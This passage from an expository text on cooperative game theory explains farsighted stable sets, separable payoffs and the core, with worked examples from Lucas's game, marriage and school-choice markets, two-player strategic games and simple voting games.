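In this part, the core means the coalition structure core, so the players need not all be in one coalition. Every separable payoff u is in the core. Suppose instead that a coalition T could give all its members more than u does. Then T would be self-sufficient, and by separability we could keep picking self-sufficient coalitions from the other players until everyone was covered. If T took its better payoffs and the other coalitions took their parts of u, the members of T would get more than in u and nobody would get less, which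 contradicts the efficiency of u.

It follows that if the core is empty, no single payoff can be a farsighted stable set.

Ray and Vohra say that an efficient payoff is in the interior of the core if no coalition smaller than the grand coalition can secure what the payoff gives its members. Such a payoff is separable because there are no families of coalitions to test for separability. So every game whose core has an interior has a single-payoff farsighted stable set. Vohra and Ray note that the set of separable payoffs contains the interior of the core and lies within the core, and that either containment can be strict.

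In the hedonic game without the tie, (3, 1, 0) is separable but not in the interior of the core, because players 1 and 2 can secure their payoffs on their own. With the tie, (2, 1, 0) is in the core but not separable. In the four-player game from the first section, players 1 and 2 can get 1 each as a pair, and so can players 3 and 4. The core of that game has no interior, but its only payoff, (1, 1, 1, 1), is separable, because when either pair secures its payoffs, the remaining two players can do the same.

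In a strictly superadditive game, where two separate coalitions can always make all their members better off by merging, the separable payoffs are exactly those in the interior of the core. If a coalition and its complement could both secure their parts of u, they could merge and give everyone more, so u would not be efficient. No smaller coalition can therefore secure its part of a separable payoff, which puts the payoff in the interior. The game where a pair earns 3 is strictly superadditive, so its single-payoff farsighted stable sets are exactly the payoffs that give everyone less than 3.

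Failures can also arise in ordinary markets. *Supplement to "Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set"* (Ray and Vohra, 2019) describes an economy with three consumers and two goods that are useful only in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Consumer 1 owns one unit of one good, and consumers 2 and 3 each own one unit of the other. The second good is in surplus, so competition drives its price to 0, and the market payoff is (1, 0, 0), which is also the only core payoff.

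This payoff isn't separable, because consumers 2 and 3 can get 0 by themselves but consumer 1 cannot get 1 alone. If all three start apart with nothing, consumer 1 needs a trading partner, and neither of the others gains anything by trading on these terms. The division (1, 0) has the same problem, though here the other side gets nothing because of competition rather than a hard bargain. Ray and Vohra show that a competitive market payoff always passes this test if consumers strictly prefer any mixture of two different bundles to the less preferred one, or to both when they are indifferent between them. Preferences over left and right shoes don't satisfy this condition.

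The link with the core is surprising because the core is a short-sighted concept, and its definition does not require a core payoff to be reachable from any other state. Ray and Vohra mention several earlier results that suggest a similar link. From the 1970s onwards, Feldman, Green and others studied whether sequences of one-step objections lead to the core. Ray proved in 1989 that no farsighted chain upsets a core outcome if each coalition in the chain is a subset of the one before. Konishi and Ray showed in 2003 that the core can be described as the limit of a process of coalition formation in real time if the players are patient enough. Theorem 2 does not require the coalitions in a chain to be nested, and it shows that a core payoff that passes the test can be reached from every other state.

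### The separable payoff in Lucas's game

Lucas's ten-player game has no stable set under one-step dominance and its core has no interior, but it does have a separable payoff. The five partnerships ({1,2}, {3,4} and so on) are self-sufficient at every core payoff, so separability always has to be checked for some coalitions.

Ray and Vohra's candidate gives 0.9 to each odd player and 0.1 to each even player.

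| Coalition | Total it gets in the candidate | Total it can earn |
|---|---|---|
| All ten players | 5 | 5 |
| A partnership | 1 | 1 |
| The five odd players | 4.5 | 4 |
| Four odd players | 3.6 | 3 at most |
| Three odd players | 2.7 | 2 at most |
| {1,4,7,9}, {3,6,7,9} or {2,5,7,9} | 2.8 | 2 |
| Any other coalition | More than 0 | 0 |

No coalition can earn more than the candidate gives it, so no division of the players can earn more than 5 in total, and the candidate is efficient. The only self-sufficient coalitions smaller than the grand coalition are the five partnerships. If we pick some partnerships and players remain, those players form whole partnerships, so we can always pick another. The candidate is therefore separable, and it is a farsighted stable set by itself.

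The chains in the proof are easy to follow here. The first imputation in the endless rotation example, from the section on nonexistence, gave 0.3 to player 1, 1 each to players 3 and 5, and 0.1 each to players 7 and 9. Suppose the players are in their partnerships with these payoffs. In each partnership, one partner gets less than in the candidate and leaves, so both get 0.

| Partnership | Payoffs at the start | Who leaves | Payoffs at the end |
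|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | Player 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 and 0 | Player 4 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 0 | Player 6 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.1 and 0.9 | Player 7 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.1 and 0.9 | Player 9 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

Once all ten players are alone, each with a payoff of 0, the partnerships form again on the new terms and every player gains. No coalition could have moved from the first imputation to the candidate in one step, because one partner in each partnership would lose, and no other coalition smaller than the grand coalition can give its members their payoffs in the candidate.

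Any core payoff passes if every odd player gets more than 0.8 but less than 1, so 0.9 is only one example. The upper limit matters because a player who gets 0 is self-sufficient alone. If player 1 got 1 and player 2 got 0, we could pick player 2 and the other four partnerships, leaving player 1 with no way to get 1.

The candidate would fail if players 6 and 7 could earn 1 together, as in Ray and Vohra's list of values. They would need exactly 1, and picking them along with {1,2}, {3,4} and {9,10} would leave players 5 and 8, who could earn nothing together. A farsighted stable set would still exist, because a different payoff would pass. If players 5 and 6 got 0.85 and 0.15, and players 7 and 8 got 0.95 and 0.05, then players 6 and 7 would need 1.1, more than the 1 they could earn.

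The payoff that gives each odd player 0.8 and each even player 0.2 fails the test, although Diamantoudi and Xue showed that it is stable under Harsanyi's rule. It fails because of the coalition of the five odd players, who make the last move under that rule. Suppose the odd players have formed this coalition and get 0.8 each, while each even player is alone and gets 0. All the even players would gain from the proposed payoff, but they can earn nothing together, and no odd player has a reason to leave.

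## Games in which a single stable payoff is guaranteed

The separability test examines one payoff at a time, but in some classes of games the players' preferences guarantee in advance that a payoff will pass. A theorem may establish only that a single-payoff farsighted stable set exists. It may also rule out farsighted stable sets with several payoffs, or show that the game has exactly one farsighted stable set.

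### Hedonic games with strict preferences

In a hedonic game, players have strict preferences if nobody gets the same payoff in two different coalitions. Diamantoudi and Xue proved in 2003 that when preferences are strict, each core payoff is a farsighted stable set by itself. Ray and Vohra derive this from separability in a few lines.

Take a core state with payoffs u, and suppose that a coalition T can secure its part of u but is not one of the coalitions in that state. Every member gets at least as much in T as in their present coalition, and since nobody is indifferent between two different coalitions, every member gets strictly more. T would then object, which is impossible in the core. The self-sufficient coalitions are therefore exactly the coalitions of the core state, and if we pick some of them, the remaining players make up the others.

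The payoff u is also efficient. If another state gave some player more and no player less, that player's coalition would be self-sufficient without being part of the core state.

Every payoff outside the core fails the test, so a hedonic game with strict preferences has a single-payoff farsighted stable set exactly when its core is nonempty. The core can be empty even when preferences are strict, as in the three-player roommate game. Ray and Vohra did not know in 2015 whether a hedonic game with a nonempty core could also have farsighted stable sets with several payoffs.

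### The top coalition property

A coalition S within a group Q is a top coalition of Q if each member of S likes S at least as much as any other coalition they could join within Q. A game has the top coalition property if every group of players has a top coalition.

Suppose each firm hires one worker, all firms rank the workers in the same order, perhaps by exam score, and everyone prefers being matched to being unmatched. In any group that contains both firms and workers, the highest-ranked worker and that worker's favourite firm in the group form a top coalition. In a group of only firms or only workers, any single member is a top coalition.

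Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez showed that a hedonic game with strict preferences and the top coalition property has exactly one core state. To find it, we take a top coalition S₁ of all the players, then a top coalition S₂ of the players who remain, and so on. Diamantoudi and Xue proved that the set containing only this state is the game's only farsighted stable set.

No chain of moves can leave the core state. The members of S₁ already get the most they can in any state, so they never move, and coalitional sovereignty prevents the others from breaking S₁ up. The members of S₂ could do better only with a partner from S₁, and none is available, so they don't move either. The same argument applies to each later coalition. Nothing dominates the core state, so every farsighted stable set must contain it. The core state also dominates every other state, so the set can contain nothing else.

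### Marriage markets

Mauleon and colleagues proved that, in a marriage market with strict preferences, a set of matchings is farsightedly stable exactly when it consists of one core matching. Gale and Shapley proved that such a market always has a nonempty core, so it always has a farsighted stable set, and every such set contains a single payoff.

In the following market, everyone would rather have either partner than none.

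| Firm | Ranking of workers | Worker | Ranking of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | B, A | B | 1, 2 |

Both firms get their first choice if firm 1 hires A and firm 2 hires B, and both workers get theirs if the firms swap workers. Any objection needs a firm and a worker who both gain, so both matchings are in the core. The other five matchings leave at least one firm and one worker unmatched, and they would gain by pairing up. Under one-step dominance, the only stable set therefore contains both core matchings.

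Farsighted workers can get from the firms' favourite matching to their own:

| Matching before the move | Who moves | What the movers gain in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–A, 2–B | Worker A leaves firm 1 | A gets a first choice instead of a second |
| 2–B | Firm 1 and worker B pair up | Firm 1 gets a worker instead of none; B gets a first choice instead of a second |
| 1–B | Firm 2 and worker A pair up | Both get a partner instead of none |

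Farsighted firms can reverse this. Firm 1 leaves B, firm 2 takes B in place of A, and firm 1 then hires A. Each core matching farsightedly dominates the other, so they can't belong to the same farsighted stable set. Each also dominates the five incomplete matchings, because any pair that isn't in the core matching includes someone who gains by leaving, and the core pairs can then form. So the market has two farsighted stable sets with one matching each, whereas one-step dominance gave one stable set containing both matchings.

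Suppose nobody in a matching μ would rather be alone. Mauleon and colleagues found that μ then farsightedly dominates another matching ν exactly when no pair matched in ν would both be worse off in μ.

If there is such a pair, neither partner ever has a reason to leave, so no chain can reach μ. Otherwise, μ can be reached in two moves. First, everyone who would gain from μ leaves their partner. Everyone who still needs a new partner is now alone, because anyone who would lose from μ had a partner who would gain and has left. Then the missing pairs of μ form, and everyone involved prefers their new partner to being alone.

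A core matching dominates every other matching because no pair can object to it. If a matching μ is outside the core, some pair would rather be matched to each other or someone would rather be single. μ does not dominate a matching in which they are, so it does not dominate every other matching.

It remains to rule out a farsighted stable set with several matchings. None of them could be in the core, since a core matching would dominate the others. Take one of them, μ, and consider only the pairs that object to it. These pairs form a smaller marriage market, which has a core matching of its own. We let the pairs in that matching form wherever both partners prefer this to μ. The result dominates μ, so it is outside the set, and some member ν of the set must dominate it. Mauleon and colleagues show that if ν contains no pair that objected to μ, then μ dominates ν by the rule above. If ν does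 contain such pairs, then ν dominates μ through a chain that starts when those pairs form. Either way, one member of the set dominates another. (They exclude matchings in which someone would rather be alone by a separate argument.)

Their theorem also implies that the two matchings outside the core in the one-step stable set of Ehlers's market with three men and three women cannot belong to a farsighted stable set. In each of them, everyone on one side would rather be single. Farsighted people on that side leave their partners, and once everyone is single, all six gain by forming the pairs of the core matching. The only farsighted stable set consists of that matching alone.

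Mauleon and colleagues argue that a core matching can be stable even if another core matching dominates it, because a group that leaves the first can expect a later chain of moves to lead back to it. In the example, the workers can bring about their favourite matching, but the firms can then undo it.

### Markets where a hospital hires several students

Mauleon and colleagues extend the theorem to hospitals that can each hire several students, if the hospitals have substitutable preferences. This means that if a hospital would choose a student from a list of applicants, it would still choose that student after another applicant dropped out. The condition excludes a hospital that wants two students as a team but neither alone.

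In these markets, a set of matchings is farsightedly stable exactly when it consists of one matching in the strong core. A matching is in the strong core if no group can rearrange its members' jobs so that at least one member gains and none loses. The ordinary core excludes a matching only if every member of some group can gain. Roth and Sotomayor's results imply that the strong core is nonempty when preferences are substitutable.

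A matching can be in the core but not in the strong core. For example, hospital H prefers hiring both students a and b to hiring a alone, and prefers a alone to b alone. Student a wants to work only at H. Student b prefers H to hospital K, and K wants b. The matching in which H employs a and K employs b is in the core, because H can gain only by employing both students, and a would not gain from b's arrival. It is not in the strong core, because if b moved to H, both H and b would gain and a would lose nothing.

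The proposed matching is not farsightedly stable. If both students start at H, nobody moves to it, because H and b would lose, a would stay in the same job, and K can't act alone. The obstacle is again a tie, since a doesn't care who else works at H.

### Roommates and couples

Klaus, Klijn and Walzl (2009), in *Farsighted Stability for Roommate Markets*, showed that the rule for when one matching dominates another in a two-sided market also holds when any two people may share a room. A single matching is therefore a farsighted stable set exactly when it is in the core.

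The rest of the marriage theorem does not carry over to roommate markets, where the core may be empty. The argument against sets with more than one matching also fails, because the pairs that object to a matching form a smaller roommate market, which may have no core matching. Klaus and colleagues give one roommate market with no farsighted stable set and another with a farsighted stable set that contains several matchings.

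Couples cause a similar problem in two-sided markets. Two doctors who live together may rank pairs of jobs, so one may turn down a good hospital if the other can't find work nearby. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (Atay, Funck and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single matching is still a farsighted stable set exactly when no individual, couple or hospital has an objection to it. But a market with such a matching can also have farsighted stable sets made up of several matchings that are all open to objections. If there is no such matching, a farsighted stable set may or may not exist.

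### Two-player strategic games

The same questions arise in two-player games where each player chooses a strategy. The outcomes are strategy profiles, which list one strategy per player, and a player moves by switching strategy while the other's stays fixed. In *Myopic and Farsighted Stable Sets in 2-player Strategic-Form Games*, Bloch and van den Nouweland (2021) studied games with finitely many strategies in which no player gets the same payoff from two different profiles.

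In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is a profile from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If no other profile is better for both players, the equilibrium is a farsighted stable set by itself. From any other profile, at least one player, say player 1, prefers the equilibrium and switches to their equilibrium strategy. If player 2 is not yet playing their own equilibrium strategy, they now gain by switching to it, so the players reach the equilibrium in at most two moves. If one profile is better for both players than every other, it is the only farsighted stable set, since nobody would ever leave it.

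A profile s forms a farsighted stable set by itself exactly when no other profile is better for both players and s farsightedly dominates at least one profile in every row and every column of the payoff table. These conditions are sufficient because, from any other profile, at least one player gains by reaching s. That player can move within the current row or column to a profile that s dominates, and then follow the chain of moves from there to s.

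A game can have several single-profile sets. In the game below, player 1 chooses the row and gets the first payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Top–Left, which is a farsighted stable set. Bottom–Right, with payoffs (2, 2), is also a farsighted stable set. Player 1 can move from Top–Left to Bottom–Left, accepting a temporary payoff of 0, and player 2 then gains by switching to Right. If player 1 then moves to Top–Right, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. Top–Right is also a farsighted stable set by itself.

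Bloch and van den Nouweland found that, among two-player games with two strategies each, only the Prisoner's Dilemma has no single-profile farsighted stable set. Suppose that the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation does not form a farsighted stable set by itself because the players can't reach it from mutual defection, even though both prefer it. If player 1 starts to cooperate, player 2 gets 3 and won't follow. Mutual defection does not form one by itself either, because nobody would leave mutual cooperation for it. The only farsighted stable set contains both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

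The result changes if the players can also switch together. Bloch and van den Nouweland proved that every finite two-player game of this kind then has a single-profile farsighted stable set. The easiest case, which Kawasaki had studied, is a game with a profile t that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. We can choose t so that no profile is better for both. From any other profile, a player who prefers t switches to the strategy that holds the other down. The second player now prefers t as well and does the same. Both then have less than in t, so they switch to t together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, t is mutual cooperation.

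One-step stable sets in these games don't usually contain a single profile. Bloch and van den Nouweland showed that a one-step stable set always exists when the players switch one at a time, and that it contains as many profiles as there are strategies in the smaller of the two players' strategy sets. They proved this by treating the two players' strategies as the two sides of a marriage market and ranking each strategy's possible partners by what the opponent would earn from playing them against it.

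### Markets with myopic and farsighted people

In real markets some people plan ahead and others don't, and a chain of moves can allow for both. A farsighted person moves only if the final matching is better for them than the present one, while a myopic person moves only if the next matching is better. A set of matchings that is internally and externally stable when these chains define dominance is called a myopic-farsighted stable set.

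A single farsighted person can determine which core matching is stable. In the market with firms 1 and 2 and workers A and B, suppose that only A is farsighted. The chain to the workers' favourite matching still works, since only A has to accept a temporary loss and the others gain immediately. The chain back would have to start with a firm giving up its worker with no immediate gain, which a myopic firm won't do. The workers' favourite matching alone therefore forms the only myopic-farsighted stable set, so B also benefits from A's foresight.

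Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2020) show in *Do Stable Outcomes Survive in Marriage Problems with Myopic and Farsighted Players?* that if everyone is myopic, the only stable set is the whole core, and if everyone is farsighted, each core matching is a stable set by itself. In a market with the top coalition property, the single core matching is the only stable set, regardless of which players are farsighted.

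In the harder case, one side is farsighted and the other is myopic, as when students are farsighted and schools with one place each are myopic.

| Student | Ranking of schools | School | Ranking of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, P, R | P | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | P, Q, R | Q | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | P, Q, R | R | 1, 2, 3 |

The best core matching for the students is 1–P, 2–R, 3–Q. Students 1 and 3 would both rather swap, which gives 1–Q, 2–R, 3–P. This matching is outside the core because student 2 prefers P to R and P prefers student 2 to student 3.

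Students 1 and 3 can reach the swap by both leaving their schools, which are then willing to fill the empty places. No chain leads back from the swap, since no student is better off in the core matching and no school gives up a student for an empty place. So the core matching can't be a stable set by itself.

The objection by student 2 and school P doesn't last either. Suppose that they have paired up, which leaves student 3 without a place. The other two students can use the schools' short-sightedness to undo this:

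| Who moves | School P | School Q | School R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2 | 1 | Empty |
| Student 3 and school Q pair up | 2 | 3 | Empty |
| Student 1 and school P pair up | 1 | 3 | Empty |
| Students 1 and 3 leave, one after the other | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| The three final pairs form | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Q takes student 3 because it prefers 3 to 1, and P takes student 1 because it prefers 1 to 2. Neither school expects its new student to leave again.

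Herings and colleagues check that the swap can be reached in this way from every other matching, so it is a stable set by itself. It is also the only stable set. A stable set without the swap would have to contain one of the four matchings that dominate the swap. The students' best core matching dominates each of those four, so it would have to be outside the set. But only the swap dominates the students' best core matching, so nothing in the set would dominate it, which contradicts the definition of a stable set.

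Suppose that all the students are farsighted and all the schools are myopic. Herings and colleagues consider the matchings that everyone prefers to being alone. If none of these makes some students better off than the students' best core matching does without hurting any other student, that core matching is a stable set by itself, and no other set of core matchings is stable. If one does, no stable set lies inside the core.

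These results require everyone who takes part in a move to gain strictly. The earlier *Matching with Myopic and Farsighted Players* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2017) required only one member of a new pair to gain, as long as the other did not lose. Under that rule, the students' best core matching is always a stable set by itself, but other stable sets may also exist. One of the paper's examples is a matching that contains only some of the pairs in the best core matching. Such sets can exist because a farsighted person who will end up with the same partner anyway may leave temporarily and disrupt someone else's match.

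### Existence for any mixture

Dogan and Ehlers (2026), in *Existence of myopic-farsighted stable sets in matching markets*, proved that a stable set exists in one-to-one markets for every mixture of myopic and farsighted people, which Herings and colleagues had not shown. They did so by constructing one. In their stable set, each farsighted person gets the same payoff in every matching, while a myopic person's payoff may vary between matchings.

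The theorem links the two extreme cases. If everyone is farsighted, the set contains one matching, and if everyone is myopic, it can be a core with several matchings. For a case in between, suppose firms 1 and 2 and workers A and B are myopic, while firm 3 and worker C are farsighted, accept only each other, and are acceptable to no one else. The stable set then contains two matchings. Firm 3 hires C in both, while the other four have different partners in each.

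Dogan and Ehlers also prove existence when larger groups can move together, and when some members of a moving group need not strictly gain. The result extends to markets in which one side can take several partners, provided every farsighted person wants only one. A market with farsighted students and myopic schools that admit many students meets this condition, but one with farsighted schools that admit many students does not.

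### Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

Many school districts assign places by Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm. Students apply to schools in order of preference, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. In the example with three students, this works as follows:

1. Student 1 applies to Q, and students 2 and 3 apply to P. P keeps student 2 and rejects student 3.
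2. Student 3 applies to Q, which keeps student 3 and rejects student 1.
3. Student 1 applies to P, which keeps student 1 and rejects student 2.
4. Student 2 is rejected by Q and ends up at R.

Student 2's application to P did not help student 2 and kept both of the others from getting their first choice. Kesten's efficiency-adjusted version, introduced in 2010, identifies applications like this one. If the student agrees to waive their priority, the algorithm removes the application and runs again. Student 3 then gets P, student 1 keeps Q, and student 2 gets R as before, which is the same outcome as the swap.

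Dogan and Ehlers prove that the adjusted algorithm's outcome is a myopic-farsighted stable set by itself whenever one side is farsighted and the other is myopic. The outcome may still be outside the core, since student 2 has a higher priority at P than student 3 does. In the example, student 2 could take the place at P, but the other two students could then force a return to the swap, with student 2 back at R. The corollary does not show that people in an actual school district look this far ahead.

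*School choice with farsighted students*, by Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, gives a similar justification for a different algorithm, top trading cycles. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Students in a closed loop get the schools they point to, and the rest repeat the process. The resulting assignment is a farsighted stable set by itself, and students need to look only three steps ahead for this to hold. The deferred acceptance assignment may not belong to any farsighted stable set. In the example, student 1 points to Q, Q to student 3, student 3 to P, and P to student 1, so top trading cycles also produces the swap. In other markets the two algorithms can give different assignments.

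### Conditions and guarantees

The table assumes strict preferences throughout, or payoffs without ties in the case of strategic games.

| Game | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic game | Nonempty core | Each core payoff is a farsighted stable set by itself |
| Hedonic game | Top coalition property | Exactly one farsighted stable set, with one payoff |
| Marriage market | None | At least one farsighted stable set; each consists of one core matching |
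| Many-to-one market | Substitutable preferences | At least one farsighted stable set; each consists of one strong core matching |
| Roommate or couples market | A matching without objections exists | Each such matching is a farsighted stable set by itself; couples markets can also have larger sets |
| School choice, farsighted students | None | The top trading cycles assignment is a farsighted stable set by itself |
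| Two-player strategic game, one player switches at a time | A Nash equilibrium that no profile improves on for both players | The equilibrium is a farsighted stable set by itself |
| Two-player strategic game, one player switches at a time | One profile is better for both players than all others | That profile is the only farsighted stable set |
| Two-player strategic game, joint switches allowed | None | At least one farsighted stable set with a single profile |
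| Marriage market, one side farsighted and the other myopic | None | The efficiency-adjusted outcome is a myopic-farsighted stable set by itself |
| Marriage market, any mixture | None | A myopic-farsighted stable set exists in which each farsighted person gets one payoff |

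## Farsighted stable sets with several payoffs

If no payoff in a game is separable, any farsighted stable set contains states with different payoffs. Some players would prefer another state in the set to the current one, so the set is internally stable only if they cannot reach the state they prefer.

The players who start a chain must end up better off. If their departure leaves their old partners no worse off, those partners have no reason to move, and the chain stops. Other players could undo the whole arrangement by leaving, but they would not gain from the change. In the hedonic game with a tie, for example, player 3 wants to replace player 2, but player 1 gains nothing by agreeing.

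### The majority game

In the three-player game where any two players, or all three, can share 1, the core is empty, so no single payoff is farsightedly stable. The three payoffs that give two players half each and the third nothing form a stable set under one-step dominance, and Ray and Vohra show that the states with these payoffs also form a farsighted stable set.

We can check internal stability from (0.5, 0.5, 0). Players 1 and 2 already have the most they can get in any member of the set, so only player 3 wants to move. If players 1 and 2 are a pair, player 3 cannot affect them. If the grand coalition has formed and player 3 leaves, player 3 gets 0 and the other two keep 0.5 each under Ray and Vohra's rule for simple games.

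One move is enough for external stability, as it is under one-step dominance. Two players who get less than 0.5 form a pair and take 0.5 each.

### The veto game

Suppose player 1 needs at least one partner to earn 1, and players 2 and 3 cannot earn anything without player 1. This is the market with one buyer and two identical sellers from the section on one-step dominance, with the buyer as player 1. Its only core payoff, (1, 0, 0), fails the separability test, as in the market for left and right shoes, so no single payoff is a farsighted stable set.

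Ray and Vohra proved that for every number c strictly between 0 and 1, there is a farsighted stable set consisting of all the states in which player 1 gets c and players 2 and 3 share the remaining 1 − c in any way.

For internal stability, suppose player 2 would gain from a move between two members of the set. Player 1 gets c in both, and player 3 loses what player 2 gains, so player 2 has to start alone. After player 2 leaves, players 1 and 3 can still earn 1 together, which is at least what they had before, so neither is worse off. Player 1 then has at least c and player 3 has more than the new split offers, so neither will move. The same argument, with players 2 and 3 swapped, covers moves that player 3 would gain from.

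For external stability, take c = 0.6. The table shows how to get from three states outside the set to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

| Payoffs at the start | Who leaves | Payoffs after that | Who moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Players 2 and 3 together | (0, 0, 0) | All three |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | Player 1 | (0, 0, 0) | All three |
| (0, 0, 0) | Nobody | (0, 0, 0) | All three |

The first row works whenever player 1 gets more than c. Players 2 and 3 then have less than 1 − c between them, so some split in the set gives both of them more. The second row works whenever player 1 gets less than c. Player 2 loses, but cannot intervene until everyone is at 0. These chains rely on the players settling on a suitable final split each time, which stricter notions of rationality may rule out.

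In the one-step stable sets described earlier, one seller always gets 0. Dutta and Vohra (2017) point out in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* that one-step stable sets of this kind fix the payoffs of players without a veto, whereas the farsighted ones fix the payoffs of players with a veto. Harsanyi's rule hardly narrows down the possible payoffs here, since any payoff that gives something to player 1 and to at least one other player is a Harsanyi stable set by itself.

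### Why the core payoff is in none of them

Ray and Vohra also proved that the veto game has no other farsighted stable sets. The proof has four steps. Let F be a farsighted stable set.

1. F contains a state x that gives all three players something. Suppose it doesn't. Then (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) is outside F, and a chain leads from it to some y in F. The last movers must all end up with more than 0, and F has no state in which everyone does, so the last move is player 1 forming a pair with player 2 or 3. Player 1 must get more than 0.9 in y. Otherwise only the partner would gain, and the partner's departure would not move the other two. By starting again from a payoff that gives player 1 more than y does, we find another state y′ in F that gives player 1 even more. Player 1 can then leave y and form the pair in y′, so one member of F dominates another.
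2. Let c be player 1's payoff in x. No state in F gives player 1 less than c, because player 1 would leave it and all three would then form x. For the same reason, no state in F that gives everyone something gives player 1 more than c.
3. F contains every split that gives player 1 exactly c. If one were missing, some z in F would dominate it. By the internal stability argument above, z must give player 1 more than c. By step 2, z then gives somebody 0, so the last move to z is player 1 forming a pair. But player 1 could leave x and form the same pair, so z would also dominate x.
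4. No state in F gives player 1 more than c. Players 2 and 3 would have less than 1 − c between them, and they would walk out to get a split from step 3 that gives both of them more.

Step 4 excludes (1, 0, 0) from every farsighted stable set. Two sellers who look only one step ahead undercut each other until they earn nothing, while farsighted sellers can withhold their goods together until the buyer accepts a worse deal. The theory doesn't determine how much worse, since c can be anything between 0 and 1.

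### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Bloch and van den Nouweland note that the only farsighted stable set contains both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. We can confirm this with the test for finite lists, using farsighted dominance in place of one-step dominance.

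Nothing dominates mutual defection. The players can't reach mutual cooperation from there, because if one starts to cooperate, the other won't follow. The two lopsided outcomes don't dominate it either, because the player who has to cooperate would get 0 instead of 1. The test therefore accepts mutual defection. It deletes the lopsided outcomes, because the player with 0 would switch to defection and get 1.

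The test also accepts mutual cooperation, the one remaining outcome, because only the lopsided outcomes dominate it and the test has already deleted both. Unlike in the veto game, the players who would gain from moving from one member of the set to the other can begin the move. But each needs the other to finish it, and once one has begun, the other no longer wants to.

### Simple games in general

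The majority game and the veto game are both simple games, in which each coalition either wins and has 1 to share, or loses and gets 0. If a coalition wins, the players outside it lose. A veto player belongs to every winning coalition. Ray and Vohra call a game oligarchic if the veto players can win by themselves, and they show that oligarchic games have single-payoff farsighted stable sets.

The separability test shows why. Suppose the veto players share 1, with each getting a positive amount, and everyone else gets 0. Any self-sufficient coalition either includes all the veto players or consists only of players who get 0. If we pick some of these coalitions and players remain, then either all the veto players remain and can win, or the remaining players all get 0.

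In a non-oligarchic game, no payoff satisfies the condition. If the game has no veto players, the core is empty. If it has some, only they can get anything in the core, so we can pick all the other players first, and the remaining veto players cannot win.

Non-oligarchic games can have farsighted stable sets of two kinds. The first kind generalises the sets in the veto game. A group K of players gets fixed positive payoffs, and everyone else splits what is left in every possible way:

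D(K, c) = {x : uᵢ(x) = cᵢ for every player i in K},

where uᵢ(x) is player i's payoff in state x. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called such sets discriminatory.

Vohra and Ray explain that a set of this kind exists if there is a blocking group B that contains no smaller blocking group and still blocks after any one of its members is swapped for any outsider. A group is blocking if the players outside it cannot win on their own. K then consists of everyone outside B. In the veto game, B is {2, 3}.

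The first condition gives internal stability. When the players move from one payoff in the set to another, the players in K gain nothing and at least one member of B loses. The gainers are therefore only part of B, so the others can still win without them and are no worse off. The second condition helps with external stability. If B gets less than its share, its members can leave together. Otherwise, if the payoffs differ from those in the set, some player in K gets less than their fixed payoff and can replace a member of B who has a high payoff in a new blocking group.

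In the majority game, the states that give player 1 exactly c also form a farsighted stable set of this kind if c is greater than 0 and less than 0.5. The upper limit is needed because, if c were 0.5 or more, players 2 and 3 could form a pair with 0.5 each, and no payoff in the set would give either of them more.

The second kind generalises the three half-half splits. Suppose we can give each player a positive weight so that the weights in every minimal winning coalition add up to 1. The states in which one of these coalitions wins and each member receives their weight form what von Neumann and Morgenstern called a main simple solution. Ray and Vohra proved that it is a farsighted stable set if, for every coalition, either that coalition or the players outside it can win.

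Ray and Vohra use a game in which player 4 wins with any one of players 1, 2 and 3, and those three also win together. It is as if three small parties had one seat each and a larger party had two. The weights are 1/3 for each small party and 2/3 for the large one, so the set has four payoffs:

(1/3, 0, 0, 2/3), (0, 1/3, 0, 2/3), (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

The members of the winning coalition get either their weight or 0 in each of these payoffs, so they never gain by moving to another one. The other players can leave or regroup without affecting them. The same game also has a discriminatory set in which the large party always gets 0.1 and the small parties share 0.9.

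A main simple solution can sometimes be a stable set for farsighted players when it is not one for players who look only one step ahead. Suppose that any four of five players can win, so each has a weight of 1/4. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0), only players 4 and 5 would gain from getting 1/4, and two players cannot win, so no payoff in the solution dominates this one in one step. But if players 4 and 5 leave, the other three lose and everyone gets 0. Any four players that include 4 and 5 can then form a winning coalition and take 1/4 each.

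### Raising the total slightly

In the veto game, player 1 loses nothing if player 3 leaves, because player 2 is just as good a partner. Now suppose that all three players together can earn 1 + δ instead of 1, for some small δ > 0, and that nothing else changes. The core now has an interior, made up of the payoffs that give players 2 and 3 each more than 0 but less than δ. Each of these payoffs is a farsighted stable set by itself.

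Ray and Vohra proved that if the default payoffs of players left behind are continuous and monotonic, there are no other farsighted stable sets, however small δ is. The proof shows, much as before, that a set with several payoffs would have to fix player 1's payoff in the states that give everyone something. To illustrate the rest of the proof, suppose that δ = 0.1, so the total is 1.1, and that player 1 gets 0.5 in all these states.

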